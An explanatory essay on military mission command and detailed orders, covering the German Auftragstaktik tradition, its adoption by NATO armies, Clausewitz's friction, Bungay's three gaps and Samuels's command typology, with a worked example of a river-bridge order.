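# Mission command and detailed orders: how much freedom to give those who carry out a plan

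## Mission orders and detailed orders: what they are and where they came from

Mission command is a way of commanding armed forces in which a superior states a task and its purpose, and the subordinate chooses the method within stated limits. Detailed orders, at the other extreme, prescribe how, when and where each action happens, and subordinates must follow them. The German word for the detailed style is *Befehlstaktik*, from *Befehl* (order). The German tradition of leaving the method to subordinates is called *Auftragstaktik*, from *Auftrag* (task). Western armies derived mission command from that tradition, mostly since the 1980s, and many now teach it as their normal way of working. Soldiers and historians still disagree about how far it should be the norm and about what the Germans actually did.

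### One bridge, ordered two ways

Suppose a brigade of some 4,000 soldiers has to cross a river at dawn. There is one bridge, and a small enemy force holds it. The brigade commander gives the job of taking it to a battalion of perhaps 700. A mission order to the battalion's commander might run like this:

> Seize the road bridge by 0500, so that the brigade can start crossing at 0530 and reach the ridge beyond before the enemy's reserves do. Stay south of the railway; the neighbouring battalion is working north of it. You have a platoon of engineers and first call on the brigade's guns. Report when you hold both banks.

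The brigade commander could instead send a detailed order:

> A Company leaves the wood at 0300, takes the farm track and reaches the west bank, 400 metres south of the bridge, by 0345. B Company follows 200 metres behind. The guns fire on the houses across the river from 0410 to 0425. At 0425 A Company crosses the bridge and clears the houses while B Company holds the west end. The engineers search the bridge for explosives from 0430. Nobody fires before 0410, and no company leaves its route or changes its timings without permission from brigade.

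Suppose that at half past three the scouts find that the bridge has already been blown up, but that there is an unguarded ford a kilometre upstream that vehicles can cross. A battalion commander with the mission order knows that the brigade needs to cross by 0530 to reach the ridge first, so the battalion can take the ford and report the change. The company commanders with the detailed order know only their routes and times, so they have to stop and ask, and the answer may come after sunrise.

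The detailed order makes synchronisation easier, though. Synchronisation means arranging the actions of several units in time and place so that each depends on the others being where the plan puts them. At 0410, for example, the gunners can open fire without calling anyone, because they know where A Company is. Under the mission order, the battalion commander has to arrange this coordination, and every later change of mind risks the guns hitting the wrong people.

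The words after "so that" in the mission order give the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state, meant to guide subordinates when the plan no longer fits. American doctrine calls the move to the ford disciplined initiative, which means following the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then acting to meet the intent and reporting the change.

### Units and levels

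Orders pass down a chain of command, in which each commander answers to one superior and directs several subordinates. An executor is an officer or unit that carries out a plan someone else approved. Most officers are executors of their superior's plan and also write the plan their subordinates carry out. The strengths below are rough, since they vary with the army and the period.

| Unit | Soldiers | Contains |
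|---|---|---|
| Squad or section | 8–12 | individual soldiers |
| Platoon | 30–40 | squads |
| Company | 100–200 | platoons |
| Battalion | 500–1,000 | companies |
| Regiment or brigade | 2,000–5,000 | battalions |
| Division | 10,000–20,000 | regiments or brigades |
| Corps | 30,000 or more | divisions |
| Army | 100,000 or more | corps |
| Army group | several hundred thousand | armies |

Soldiers also distinguish three levels of war. The tactical level is the fighting of battles and engagements, such as the one for the bridge. At the operational level, commanders combine battles into a campaign and decide why the army should cross this river and where it goes next. Strategy concerns the aims of the war and the means a state gives to it. Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. In the U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), the vice chief of staff treats the division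 as the main tactical unit and tells the service to put more weight on the operational level, so that winning battles contributes to a larger goal. Auftragstaktik has a misleading name, because it is not only about tactics. David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, describes it as a method of leadership that the Germans always meant for the operational level as well.

### The range between the two styles

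Mission orders and detailed orders are the ends of a range, and most real orders, including both bridge orders, fall somewhere between them. The mission order fixes a time and a boundary, and the detailed order still leaves A Company's commander to work out how to clear a house.

The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) defines mission command as an approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation". How much freedom subordinates get therefore depends on the situation. The manual describes a mission order as a technique for writing orders, not a separate type of order. The writer stresses the result and the reason for it, and adds only essential coordination.

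The level of control is how much a superior prescribes and supervises in a given operation or phase. The U.S. Army advises commanders to tighten it where several units depend on one another's timing, as when they breach an obstacle, land troops by helicopter or cross a river, and to relax it in a pursuit or an advance to find the enemy. A single operation can need both. In a helicopter assault, the flight and the landing run to a precise schedule, while the plan for the fight on the ground needs less detail. Similarly, the battalion can take the bridge in whatever way it likes, but when 4,000 soldiers and their vehicles then queue to cross it, somebody has to set the order in which they go. A commander can also give fewer instructions to a well-trained battalion they know and trust than to an unfamiliar one that arrived yesterday. Whether an army "practises mission command" therefore rarely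 has a yes or no answer, because it depends on the level of command and the phase of the operation.

A superior who gives a loose order can still check how the subordinate plans to carry it out. In April 1864, during the American Civil War, Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to break up the Confederate army in front of him and push as far into enemy country as he could. Grant promised to leave him "free to execute it" in his own way, but also asked for his plan as early as possible. In a reply dated six days after Grant's letter, Sherman set out the plan and restated its purpose in his own words. Armies now call this step the backbrief, in which a subordinate explains to the superior, before execution, how he understands the task and means to carry it out.

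### From Jena to the drill regulations

The familiar account traces mission orders to the Prussian army's defeat by the French at Jena and Auerstedt in October 1806. A group of officers around Gerhard von Scharnhorst then set about rebuilding the army, and the U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 presents Auftragstaktik as a result of their reforms. The passage is careless with facts, dating Jena to 1809 and calling the Franco-Prussian War of 1870 "Franco-Russian". It also lists Helmuth von Moltke, later chief of the Prussian general staff, as a reformer beside Scharnhorst, but Moltke was five years old at the time of Jena.

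These slips do not refute the claim, but the historian Stephan Leistenschneider's research poses a more serious difficulty. Stahel calls his study of the German army from 1871 to 1914 the seminal work in the field. Leistenschneider found that Auftragstaktik was not a direct result of the post-Jena reforms, which gave later innovators little more than an intellectual starting point. Robert Citino, another historian of the German army, leans the opposite way and writes of an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to 1945. The later record supports Leistenschneider, because an army that had long accepted independence for its officers would hardly have needed a royal order to introduce it in 1858, or have argued about it for decades afterwards.

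That order came from Prince William, who became regent of Prussia in 1858 and put a fairly junior general, Albrecht von Roon, in charge of reorganising the army. Roon wanted to make it less rigid, above all in peacetime training. In the Cabinet Order of 16 December 1858, later nicknamed the "Magna Charta of Independence", the prince attacked superiors who intervene too early. He argued that they kill their subordinates' pleasure in the service and stop them from learning independence. They also keep doing their previous job instead of preparing for higher things. He said generals had a duty to oppose "this evil".

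The battlefield argument for giving subordinates more freedom drew on what Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, called friction, the accumulated chance, error, delay and ignorance that make real operations differ from plans. Changes in weapons strengthened the argument. Breech-loading rifles made dense columns suicidal, so infantry spread out and junior officers made more of the decisions. In the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870–71, many of those officers acted without waiting for orders, and observers thought they sometimes made up for their generals' mistakes. But this practice was uneven. On the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870, the Prussian general August von Goeben complained of hearing that nobody should take a step without an order, and kept telling his own subordinates to act independently.

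After the victories, a group of officers whom their contemporaries called the "normal-tacticians", including the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski, wanted the army to cut back discretion sharply and make standard procedures binding. They worried that discipline would suffer, because an officer allowed to interpret an order might read into it whatever he already wanted to do. They also could not see how dozens of leaders, each deciding separately, would bring mass and firepower together at one place, as a modern infantry attack required. One of them argued that even the best generals and ideally trained junior leaders would achieve little with troops who had not drilled in fixed formations under firm control of fire. In his view, the whole army should therefore learn the same forms by precise rules, and individual judgement could have whatever room remained.

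Stahel thinks these concerns reasonable, and the normal-tacticians' technical point is hard to dispute, since gunners like those at the bridge can help only if they know where everyone will be. Among their opponents, the generals Wilhelm von Blume and Sigismund von Schlichting championed independence but warned against making it a law, and accepted that some situations call for tighter control. The two camps disagreed about whether an officer should, by default, begin with the prescribed form or with the purpose.

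The drill regulations of 1888 favored orders that state a purpose. The U.S. Army's account of the origins ends there, with *Auftragstaktik* codified, but the word itself entered German military publications only in the 1890s, alongside rivals such as *Auftragsverfahren* (roughly, "task procedure"). The dispute then resumed under the new name. According to Stahel, the advocates of independence prevailed only after the Germans had studied the Boer War of 1899–1902 and the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and the army wrote the principle into its regulations again in 1906.

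### Adoption by the NATO armies

American officers had encountered the idea long before they adopted it from abroad. The US Army's field regulations of 1905 stated that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate", and advised against detailed instructions where the situation might change before the order arrived. Daily practice was different, and in the twentieth century the army took many of its habits of command from corporate management, which favored central planning and measurement.

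The US Army moved towards mission command with AirLand Battle, a doctrine it adopted in 1982 for a war against larger Soviet forces in Europe. The doctrine emphasised speed and decentralisation. *Emerging Disruptive Technologies And Mission Command Principles* (Berntsen, Hürlimann and Kern, 2026) traces the vocabulary from there. The elements of mission command appeared in different manuals under various names until the 1993 edition of FM 100-5, the army's main operations manual, began to bring them together. It defined commander's intent and required soldiers to know the intent of the commanders two levels above them. In the bridge example, a company commander should know the intent of both the battalion and brigade commanders. The term "mission command" followed in 2003.

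As the term caught on, its meaning blurred. By 2012 "mission command" had replaced "command and control" in the army's manuals and stood for a philosophy, a staff function and the system of people and networks that supports a commander. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) announced the revision meant to end the confusion. The 2019 edition of ADP 6-0 restored "command and control" as the general term and kept "mission command" for the army's approach to it. That edition still appears to be current. USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), a draft list of manuals from the army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, dates ADP 6-0 to 31 July 2019, and Berntsen and colleagues, writing in October 2026, use its seven principles as the army's present doctrine. The manual also implements a NATO agreement on the command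 of allied land forces.

*Brits on a Mission*, a March 2025 essay by a self-described old-timer who still favours mission command, says that the British Army and nearly all its NATO allies were committed to detailed orders for most of the Cold War. Veterans of the Second World War wrote that doctrine for a defence in which the allied corps stood side by side in West Germany and aimed to hold the line until the threat or use of nuclear weapons forced a political settlement. After years of rehearsing one defensive plan, a corps commander did not want brigades to depart from it on their own initiative.

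General Sir Nigel Bagnall argued that defence alone could produce only a stalemate, and that an army that wanted more needed commanders who could spot a passing opportunity and exploit it without waiting. The debate ran from about 1985 to 1995. According to the essay, it ended largely because officers who had learned mission command at Sandhurst, the British Army's officer academy, replaced retiring officers who had not. The army thus changed its command style after changing its view of how to win. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has reopened the question of how to win too. Recent drafts of British doctrine refer to "the relearned primacy of defence", and British officers are again debating how much initiative is useful in such a defence.

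## Why plans and outcomes diverge: friction and the three gaps

Clausewitz writes in *On War* that "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He explains this friction with the story of a traveller who wants to cover two more stages, four or five leagues, before the day ends. This should be easy with good post-horses on a high road. But at the next-to-last station there are no horses, or only bad ones. The country turns hilly, the road gets worse, night falls, and the traveller is glad to find any lodging at all. A series of ordinary mishaps has ruined the plan, and Clausewitz argues that the same happens in war.

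More can go wrong for an army than for a traveller. A battalion consists of individuals, however solid it looks under its commander, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. If each of 700 soldiers independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of holding up a night march, at least one of them will do so about half the time. Danger and exhaustion raise the odds. Fog hides the enemy, keeps a battery from firing at the right moment and stops a report from reaching the general, while rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Because friction in an army can occur anywhere, rather than at a few known points as in a machine, nobody can calculate it in advance.

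In this chapter, Clausewitz relies on the general to overcome friction. The general needs a strong will (though it wears out the army along with the obstacles) and enough experience to sense what will work, and should not expect a precision that friction rules out. Clausewitz does not conclude that subordinates should have more freedom. Friction alone is not an argument for mission command, because a general who takes it seriously could just as well simplify the plan, allow spare time for every march and drill the troops harder.

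### How far ahead a plan can reach

Moltke turned the point about precision into a limit on planning. In his essay "On Strategy" (1871), excerpted on the quotations site WIST, he wrote that no plan of operations extends "with any certainty" beyond the first contact with the enemy's main force, because victory or defeat in that battle changes the situation too much for anyone to foresee what follows. The popular version, that no plan survives contact with the enemy, is a much stronger claim. Moltke left plenty of room for planning everything up to the first big battle.

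Samuels (2014), in *Friction, Chaos and Order(s)*, compares this with weather forecasting. Forecasts a few days ahead can be quite good, and anyone can predict that January will be colder than July, but nobody can say months ahead whether it will snow on a particular day. Samuels uses the comparison to settle a dispute about Clausewitz. Alan Beyerchen argued that Clausewitz saw war as non-linear, meaning that small causes can have disproportionate effects. Terence Holmes objected that Clausewitz put great weight on planning. Samuels thinks Clausewitz could consistently have seen war as non-linear and still valued planning highly.

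### Bungay's three gaps

Stephen Bungay, a military historian who spent 17 years at the Boston Consulting Group, applied these ideas to management in *The Art of Action* (2011). In a passage reproduced on the podcast page *Traction Heroes Ep. 29* (2026), he says that detailed plans, supervision and measurement work well in a stable, predictable environment. In an unpredictable one, he argues, three gaps appear, and people react to each in a way that seems sensible but makes matters worse. They do this, he explains, because uncertainty makes them uncomfortable and they try to eliminate it (quoted in Cranfield University's *Book Review*, 2018).

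The knowledge gap is the difference between what commanders would like to know and what they know. They usually react by asking for more information, but collecting it takes time, and much of it may be irrelevant or wrong. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the battle of the Somme, a British brigade made large gains at Thiepval. Samuels recounts that all three divisional commanders in the corps asked its commander to send the reserve there. He wanted to know more before he wrote detailed orders for troops whose ability he doubted. German counterattacks retook the ground, and the British did not capture Thiepval until 27 September. The reserve might have failed too, but the corps commander missed the chance to use it there while he waited for more information.

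Moltke's alternative was to plan less and to base decisions on what one does know. Bungay's *Strategy as Intent* quotes his 1869 guidance to senior commanders, in which he told them not to command more than was strictly necessary or plan beyond the circumstances they could foresee.

Commanders also face an alignment gap between what they want people to do and what people do. They tend to respond with more detailed instructions. Bungay objects that the more an order specifies, the less likely it is to fit the situation, and that subordinates lose confidence when events depart from it. Detail also obscures the main point. CustomerThink's *Book Recommendation*, a summary of the book, adds that detailed instructions signal to subordinates that their superiors do not trust them to take the initiative.

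According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, Moltke was appalled by how much paper officers used for orders in the general staff's war games of 1858. He told them that an order should normally contain only what the subordinate cannot work out alone.

But short orders did not close the gap by themselves. After the war of 1866 against Austria, Moltke criticised both "the lack of direction from above" and the independent actions of his own subordinates, some of whom had got into difficulties and lost men unnecessarily. He wanted every level to understand enough of the higher command's intentions to act sensibly without further orders, rather than to have less freedom. The commander's intent and the backbrief both serve that purpose.

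The effects gap is the difference between what actions should achieve and what they do achieve. When results disappoint, superiors add controls. They may ask for more reports, set more targets or take over the work themselves. Moltke warned that a leader who does other people's jobs ends up with more tasks than he can carry out. In *The Art of Action*, a review of the book for the Royal Air Force's journal, Parton warns of a related danger, that metrics can lead people to pursue what is measured and lose sight of the aim. Moltke's answer was to let subordinates adjust their actions as they saw the results. Bungay adds that subordinates need boundaries wide enough for real decisions but narrow enough that one mistake does not lead to disaster.

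In Bungay's reading, Moltke saw that the more closely subordinates agree on what to achieve and why, the more autonomy a superior can grant them. Bungay thinks most people instead treat alignment and autonomy as a trade-off. In the Strategy Meets Reality Podcast's *How Mission Command Solves The Strategy–Execution Gap*, he concedes that Moltke's critics had a point, because low-level initiative produces chaos without a system for alignment.

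His claim that the usual reactions make matters worse is too strong as a general rule. At the bridge, new information from the scouts revealed the ford, and detailed instructions let the guns fire safely at 0410. Whether more detail helps depends on how much it improves the decision and how much time it takes. Bungay's evidence, largely historical cases and his own work with companies, does not settle this. *Closing Implementation Gaps*, a review in strategy+business, found the book's invented management sessions its least satisfactory part. The three gaps are more useful for locating a problem, because a commander who lacks information needs a different remedy from one whose subordinates have misunderstood the aim.

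### Samuels's eight command approaches

Samuels turned each gap into a yes-or-no question, which gives eight possible combinations of answers. Does the superior know more about the local situation than the subordinates do? Should the subordinates use their initiative rather than do as they are told? Will the superior intervene if events depart from the plan?

| Superior's local knowledge | Subordinates should | If the superior intervenes | If the superior does not |
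|---|---|---|---|
| Less than subordinates' | use initiative | Enthusiastic amateur | Mission command |
| Less than subordinates' | follow orders | Restrictive control | Detached control |
| More than subordinates' | use initiative | Directive control | Umpiring |
| More than subordinates' | follow orders | Logistic control | Neglected control |

These are theoretical extremes, and Samuels accepts that each question has a range of answers. For most of the article he calls mission command "directive command" to distinguish the abstract type from the doctrines of particular armies.

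Samuels considers four of the eight dysfunctional in any kind of war. An enthusiastic amateur interferes with capable subordinates who know more. An umpire knows more than the subordinates but lets them go wrong. In detached and neglected control, the superior gives subordinates binding orders, then leaves them to struggle when the orders no longer fit the situation. Samuels suspects that modern Western armies may actually practise detached control, whatever their manuals recommend. The other four are all useful in some circumstances.

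Mission command suits situations where well-trained subordinates know more than their superior. Orders are short, so they go out quickly. But the subordinates must be able and willing to act, and the superior must tolerate some honest mistakes.

**Directive control** keeps the subordinates' initiative but adds a superior who knows more, usually because he has gone to see for himself. On 14 May 1940, when the German breakthrough in the Ardennes was most vulnerable, the corps commander Heinz Guderian visited his forward regiments, and Gerd von Rundstedt, who commanded the army group, visited Guderian. Samuels rates this as the best of the approaches because the commander decides both quickly and well. But a commander can be in only one place, so units elsewhere still have to manage without him.

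**Logistic control** suits detailed orders best, because the superior knows more than the subordinates, can predict the effects of the orders and intervenes to enforce them. Even Moltke used it in August 1870. He knew the roads and the position of every formation and feared gridlock, so he bypassed two army commanders and sent detailed orders straight to several corps. Samuels thinks the Soviet army, which believed that war followed calculable laws, may have aimed to work this way in the 1980s.

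Under **restrictive control**, superiors know less than their subordinates but still issue definitive orders and intervene to enforce them. Some commanders do this out of arrogance, or because they overrate what they know and believe they are practising logistic control, but sometimes there is no good alternative. Britain raised its New Army divisions from volunteers after war broke out in 1914. In one of them, the 21st, every battalion commander had come out of retirement and nearly all the other regimental officers were newly commissioned. Senior commanders judged that such formations could at first manage only the simplest manoeuvres, under detailed orders. Samuels ranks restrictive control last of the four approaches for both the speed and the quality of decisions, but mission command with the same troops might have gone worse. Restrictive control can also perpetuate itself, because soldiers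 who are never allowed to use their judgement do not develop it.

Samuels concludes that no approach is best in every situation, and that a commander's first task is to judge correctly who knows more. He still recommends mission command as the default. He bases his ranking on reasoning backed by examples rather than on a dataset of battles.

### When the superior knows more

The case for that default rests on the premise that war is chaotic, so distant superiors rarely know the local situation as well as the people in it. But a battle may be just as unpredictable to a lieutenant as to a general. Initiative helps only if the people on the spot also know the facts on which the decision depends better than their superiors do. The battalion at the bridge can see the ford but not an enemy column ten kilometres away that will reach it at sunrise, and brigade headquarters may know about that column.

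German officers saw early that technology can change who knows what. Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the general staff until 1906, imagined the supreme commander as a modern Alexander, sitting in a comfortable chair with a map and directing armies by telephone. The equipment of 1914 was not nearly good enough for this. According to *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, the German Second Army had no wire link to its corps until after the battle of St Quentin, at the end of August, and each cavalry division had four radio stations of very limited range.

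Between the wars, some contributors to German military magazines argued that improvements in radio had reduced the friction between levels of command and therefore the need for independence. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, notes that they questioned whether the problem Auftragstaktik was meant to solve was still as great, without disputing its value.

The Second World War partly proved them right. The historian Marco Sigg studied three German divisions and found relatively little Auftragstaktik at the tactical level. Stahel reports that better communications and the habit of leading from the front let superiors direct their subordinates so closely that the subordinates had little scope or need to act independently. A 1944 training document put adherence to orders at 95 per cent and deviation at 5 per cent, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a count. Sigg's divisions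 were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942–43, so the finding may not hold for a fast advance. It does count against Samuels's description of mission command as the German army's default preference for more than a century, and against his expectation that superiors will know more only for brief periods.

An article in Wavell Room (2020), a British site for military debate, applies an older argument to newer technology. It holds that increasingly sophisticated decision support should give the higher commander more insight in most operations. The article also raises the question of what subordinates should do when the commander has misunderstood the situation so badly that the intent makes no sense. Mission command depends on the superior's knowledge too, because the superior chooses the aim.

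If a superior knows more than the subordinates but says nothing and lets them decide, mission command has turned into umpiring. The superior can avoid this by giving detailed orders or by passing the knowledge down. Brigade can use the same radio that brings in the battalion's reports to warn the battalion about the enemy column, and the battalion commander can combine that warning with what the scouts have seen. Better communications therefore do not automatically favour central control. They favour it most where many units have to be coordinated, as in the queue to cross the bridge, and where explaining the whole picture to everyone would take too long.

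Central control also takes time, even when the information is excellent. Headquarters has to collect reports, make sense of them and write orders detailed enough to follow to the letter. Samuels cites a statistical analysis by Jim Storr, a former writer of British doctrine, in which two sides that decide at the same speed most often reach a stalemate, even if one makes much better decisions. A side that decides twice as fast almost always wins, provided its decisions meet a minimum standard. Samuels does not say what that minimum is, so we cannot tell from this result how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed.

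The enemy can also jam a radio or destroy a headquarters. Samuels expects that troops who have not been trained to act on their own initiative will then stay passive until new orders arrive. An army that controls its units closely while the radios work therefore still has to train them to act alone, even though close control gives them little practice at it.

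## How a mission order works, and when a subordinate may depart from it

The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 describes how a superior prepares a mission order and how a subordinate carries it out. The bridge order from the first section can illustrate the steps.

### From intent to backbrief

The brigade commander starts with the intent, which may cover the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the end state. The purpose is broader than the reason for any one task. In the battalion's order, the reason was that the brigade had to reach the ridge before the enemy's reserves. The brigade's intent would also include why it needs the ridge, perhaps to shield another brigade crossing further south. Key tasks are those the brigade must do as a whole, such as crossing the river. Seizing the bridge is only one battalion's task, and the brigade must still cross if the bridge is lost. The end state is how things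 should stand afterwards, for example with the brigade on the ridge and the enemy's reserves still east of it.

The U.S. Army warns that a commander's statement of intent is probably too long if it runs past a brief paragraph, because soldiers two levels below the commander should be able to remember it. Commanders should write it themselves and, where possible, deliver it face to face so that subordinates can ask questions. William Slim, who led British forces in Burma, recalled that he never wrote a whole operation order during the Second World War, but always drafted the paragraph stating his intention.

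The order then gives each subordinate a task and the reason for it, and leaves out whatever standing procedures already cover. Numbered checkpoints on the map can make the plan easier to change, because the battalion commander can report a move to checkpoint 7 without describing a new route over the radio.

A superior who delegates a task should also reduce its risk by limiting the number of tasks and supplying troops, equipment, information and time. In the bridge order, the engineers and the priority for artillery fire help reduce that risk. The brigade commander sets limits, such as the railway boundary, and may also reserve some decisions. The commander can delegate authority but remains responsible for the result, so must keep checking on the battalion after issuing the order.

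The backbrief is the easiest time to check a subordinate's plan. *Paying the Mission Command Bill (Mission Command response)*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, quotes the officer Rupert Hoskin on what happens when commanders treat staying out of the way as a virtue. They give vague guidance and tell themselves that the subordinate will learn by working things out. When the plan goes wrong, they step in and control everything tightly, which annoys everyone. Hoskin would rather expose the plan's flaws at the backbrief, before anyone carries it out.

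### How tightly to hold the plan

The commander also has to choose the level of control. U.S. Army officers begin with the factors they use to analyse any mission: the mission, the enemy, terrain and weather, the troops and support available, time, and civilians. ADP 6-0 adds ten considerations, which fall into three groups.

| Group | Considerations |
|---|---|
| The operation | the enemy's position and capabilities; how much synchronisation the operation needs; constraints from higher headquarters; risk |
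| Law and ethics | legal and ethical ambiguity; rules of engagement, which govern when troops may use force |
| The people | the unit's cohesion; training; trust; shared understanding |

Commanders should allow as much freedom as the acceptable risk permits. The manual does not weight the considerations it lists, so two competent commanders could read the same list and choose differently. Some of the considerations can change within hours, as they do at the river when the fight for the bridge ends and the crossing begins. Trust and training change much more slowly, so a commander mostly has to work with what the unit already has. Even under tight control, subordinates must use their initiative if their orders stop making sense.

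Crane (2017), in *Mission Command and Multi-Domain Battle Don’t Mix*, argues that the need for synchronisation will increasingly outweigh the other factors. He expects commanders facing an enemy who can contest the air, the sea, space and computer networks simultaneously to open short windows of superiority by carefully timing the actions of all the services. A unit that moves when it sees fit could miss the window or spoil it for others, so Crane thinks independent initiative can no longer be the default. His argument fits the list above, but if he is right, most large operations against a strong enemy belong near the tightly controlled end of the range.

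### When to leave the plan

The U.S. Army spreads its rule for departing from orders over several paragraphs. Put in sequence, it works like this:

1. Do the orders still fit the situation? Subordinates follow them until they do not. The enemy may have done something unforeseen, a worse threat may have appeared, or an opportunity may offer a better chance of success than the original plan.
2. Would the new action further the higher commander's intent?
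3. Does the benefit outweigh the risk of desynchronising the operation, which would leave other units relying on something that will not happen?
4. Is there time to ask? If so, subordinates try to report the new situation and recommend what to do, so that the commander can work out the effect on everyone else and arrange support. If they cannot reach the commander, or a fleeting opportunity would pass first, they must act.
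5. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, provided they can do so within the intent.

Subordinates who depart from an order report the change as soon as they can. Mission command makes initiative a duty. The US Army's 1941 field manual told soldiers that inaction and neglected opportunities would bring more severe censure than an error of judgement.

In the river example, the scouts report at 0330 that the enemy has destroyed the bridge. In the first section there was an unguarded ford one kilometre upstream, but suppose the nearest ford is three kilometres away.

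The orders clearly no longer fit the situation. Taking the ford serves the intent if vehicles can use it and the brigade can still reach the ridge before the enemy despite the detour. If the enemy's reserves will reach the ridge by six and the brigade cannot arrive before seven, taking the ford would not serve the intent, and the battalion commander should report that instead.

The move could also disrupt other units. The gunners have prepared to fire around the bridge, and the brigade's vehicles are lining up on the road to it. If the ford lies north of the railway, the battalion would enter its neighbour's area in the dark, and the neighbour's soldiers may mistake it for the enemy. The battalion commander would have to warn the neighbour before anyone crossed the railway.

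The distance to the ford determines whether there is time to ask. If the battalion covers three kilometres an hour at night and needs half an hour to secure both banks, it must set off at once to hold the ford by 0500. If the ford were one kilometre away, the battalion could wait until 0410, and those forty minutes might well be enough to get an answer from brigade.

The battalion commander should therefore start the leading company towards the ford and report while it marches. This commits little, because brigade has most of an hour to recall the company. The commander should not redirect the brigade's vehicles, however, because only brigade headquarters can see the whole queue.

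Weighing the disruption that a departure would cause is the hardest part of the rule, because subordinates must estimate the harm to units they cannot see. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli chief of staff, Moshe Dayan, gave his brigade commanders so much independence that they failed to coordinate their movements. Dayan later wrote that the army's capacity for misadventure had been limitless. At one point in the campaign, a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective.

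The instruction to act when in doubt applies only to doubt about whether to call first. It does not permit subordinates to act when they doubt that the action serves the intent.

Sometimes events make the commander's intent out of date as well. *Paying the Mission Command Bill (Mission Command response)* gives a subordinate more freedom in that case. The subordinate recognises that the situation differs from the plan, works out what it is, and then asks what the commander would want if he were present and understood it equally well. The solution has to lie within the subordinate's authority and should reach the original end state. If that end state no longer makes sense, the subordinate aims for one that at least helps friendly forces. This approach covers a case that the American rule leaves open, but it relies on a guess about the commander's judgement.

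The U.S. Army uses the airborne landing in Sicily in July 1943 as an example of initiative. Some 3,400 American paratroopers were supposed to form a buffer ahead of the landings from the sea, but winds of up to 40 knots scattered them far from their drop zones. Small groups cut telephone lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy troops they found, rather than spend hours trying to reassemble. Some German reports put their numbers ten times too high. The rule was easy to apply here because the plan had collapsed, nobody could ask for new orders, and almost any attack on the defenders served the purpose.

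Less clear-cut cases tend to be judged by hindsight. Crane complains that whether initiative counts as "disciplined", or a risk as "prudent", usually depends on the result. Historians praise Guderian for stretching permission for a reconnaissance in force into a drive towards the Channel in May 1940. They condemn the Japanese general Mutaguchi Renya for similar boldness in 1944, when his advance into India ended in disaster at Imphal and Kohima. The procedure above partly addresses this problem, because a superior can check afterwards whether an officer asked the right questions with the information available at the time. Officers will trust that standard only if superiors also apply it to departures that fail.

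### Command by negation

The battalion commander who reports while already on the move is using something close to what the US Navy calls command by negation. A ship's captain announces an intended action and proceeds unless the superior directs otherwise. The navy developed the practice in the 1980s, when radar aircraft, satellites and undersea sensors threatened to give a single commander more information than he or she could handle. Under its composite warfare commander concept, several subordinates each handle one area of the fighting, and the overall commander can overrule them. Under a similar US Army rule, subordinates report what they intend to do, as far as possible, and then do it unless the commander specifically refuses permission.

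Schaub (2017), an army major writing at the Naval War College, argues in *Mission Command and the United States Navy* that the navy's concept resembles mission command only in its decentralised execution, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat the two as compatible. In his view, mission command accepts uncertainty and lets people work with less information, while the navy's system tries to reduce uncertainty by sending constant data to a commander who can overrule the people on the spot. On a scale of how detailed orders are, he puts the navy in the middle and the wartime German army at the freer end. He expects the navy's approach to slow decisions, depend on vulnerable networks and weaken the habit of initiative.

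Schaub overstates the case when he describes a default requirement for approval, because a captain who hears nothing treats the silence as consent and goes ahead. His point about networks is stronger. The superior can object only if the report arrives, and silence may mean agreement, a jammed radio or an unread message. If the link fails, captains who have learned to proceed will do so without a check, while those used to expecting a veto may hesitate.

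The method works best when an action takes some time to become irreversible. The hour's march to the ford gives brigade time to veto the move if, for instance, it knows of an enemy column heading the same way. If the battalion commander gave only a minute's notice before blowing up the only other bridge in the area, brigade would have no real chance to object.

### Does the intent get through?

All of this assumes that subordinates know what their commander wants. Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, tested part of that assumption by collecting 97 written statements of intent. They ranged from 21 to 484 words, and many did not follow the army's guidance on content and structure. In *Sources of Power*, Klein cites a 1990 study by William Crain, who found that only 19 per cent of intent statements mentioned the purpose of the mission.

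Many commanders put the method in the intent statement instead. One brigade commander at the army's National Training Center in California, who took pride in his intent statements, wrote a long paragraph that told each unit what to do. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the mission, he replied with some irritation that if the battalion did not get its job right, another task force could not get through. That reply was arguably the better statement of intent. In *Commander's Intent*, Dotterer describes company commanders who also issued lengthy guidance under that heading, until the intent and the plan became hard to tell apart. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander’s Intent* adds that commanders do not always write the statement themselves.

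Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at the US Military Academy, tested whether subordinates would act as their commander wanted. His experiment, part of his 1995 doctoral research, used two tank battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry battalion, all on active duty. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write a battalion order with an intent statement. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. They thought they were just practising writing orders.

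Shattuck's team then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their own missions but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement contained enough information to guide them in both. Each battalion commander explained what he expected the company commanders to do, and the company commanders separately gave their decisions. The battalion commander then judged whether those decisions matched what he had expected.

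Sixteen company commanders each responded to two reports, making 32 decisions in all. The battalion commanders accepted 17, or 53 per cent, as matching their intent. Three of the 17 matched only by luck, because the company commander had misread the information. In another three, the action differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate's thinking was broadly right. Excluding those six leaves 11 matches out of 32, or 34 per cent.

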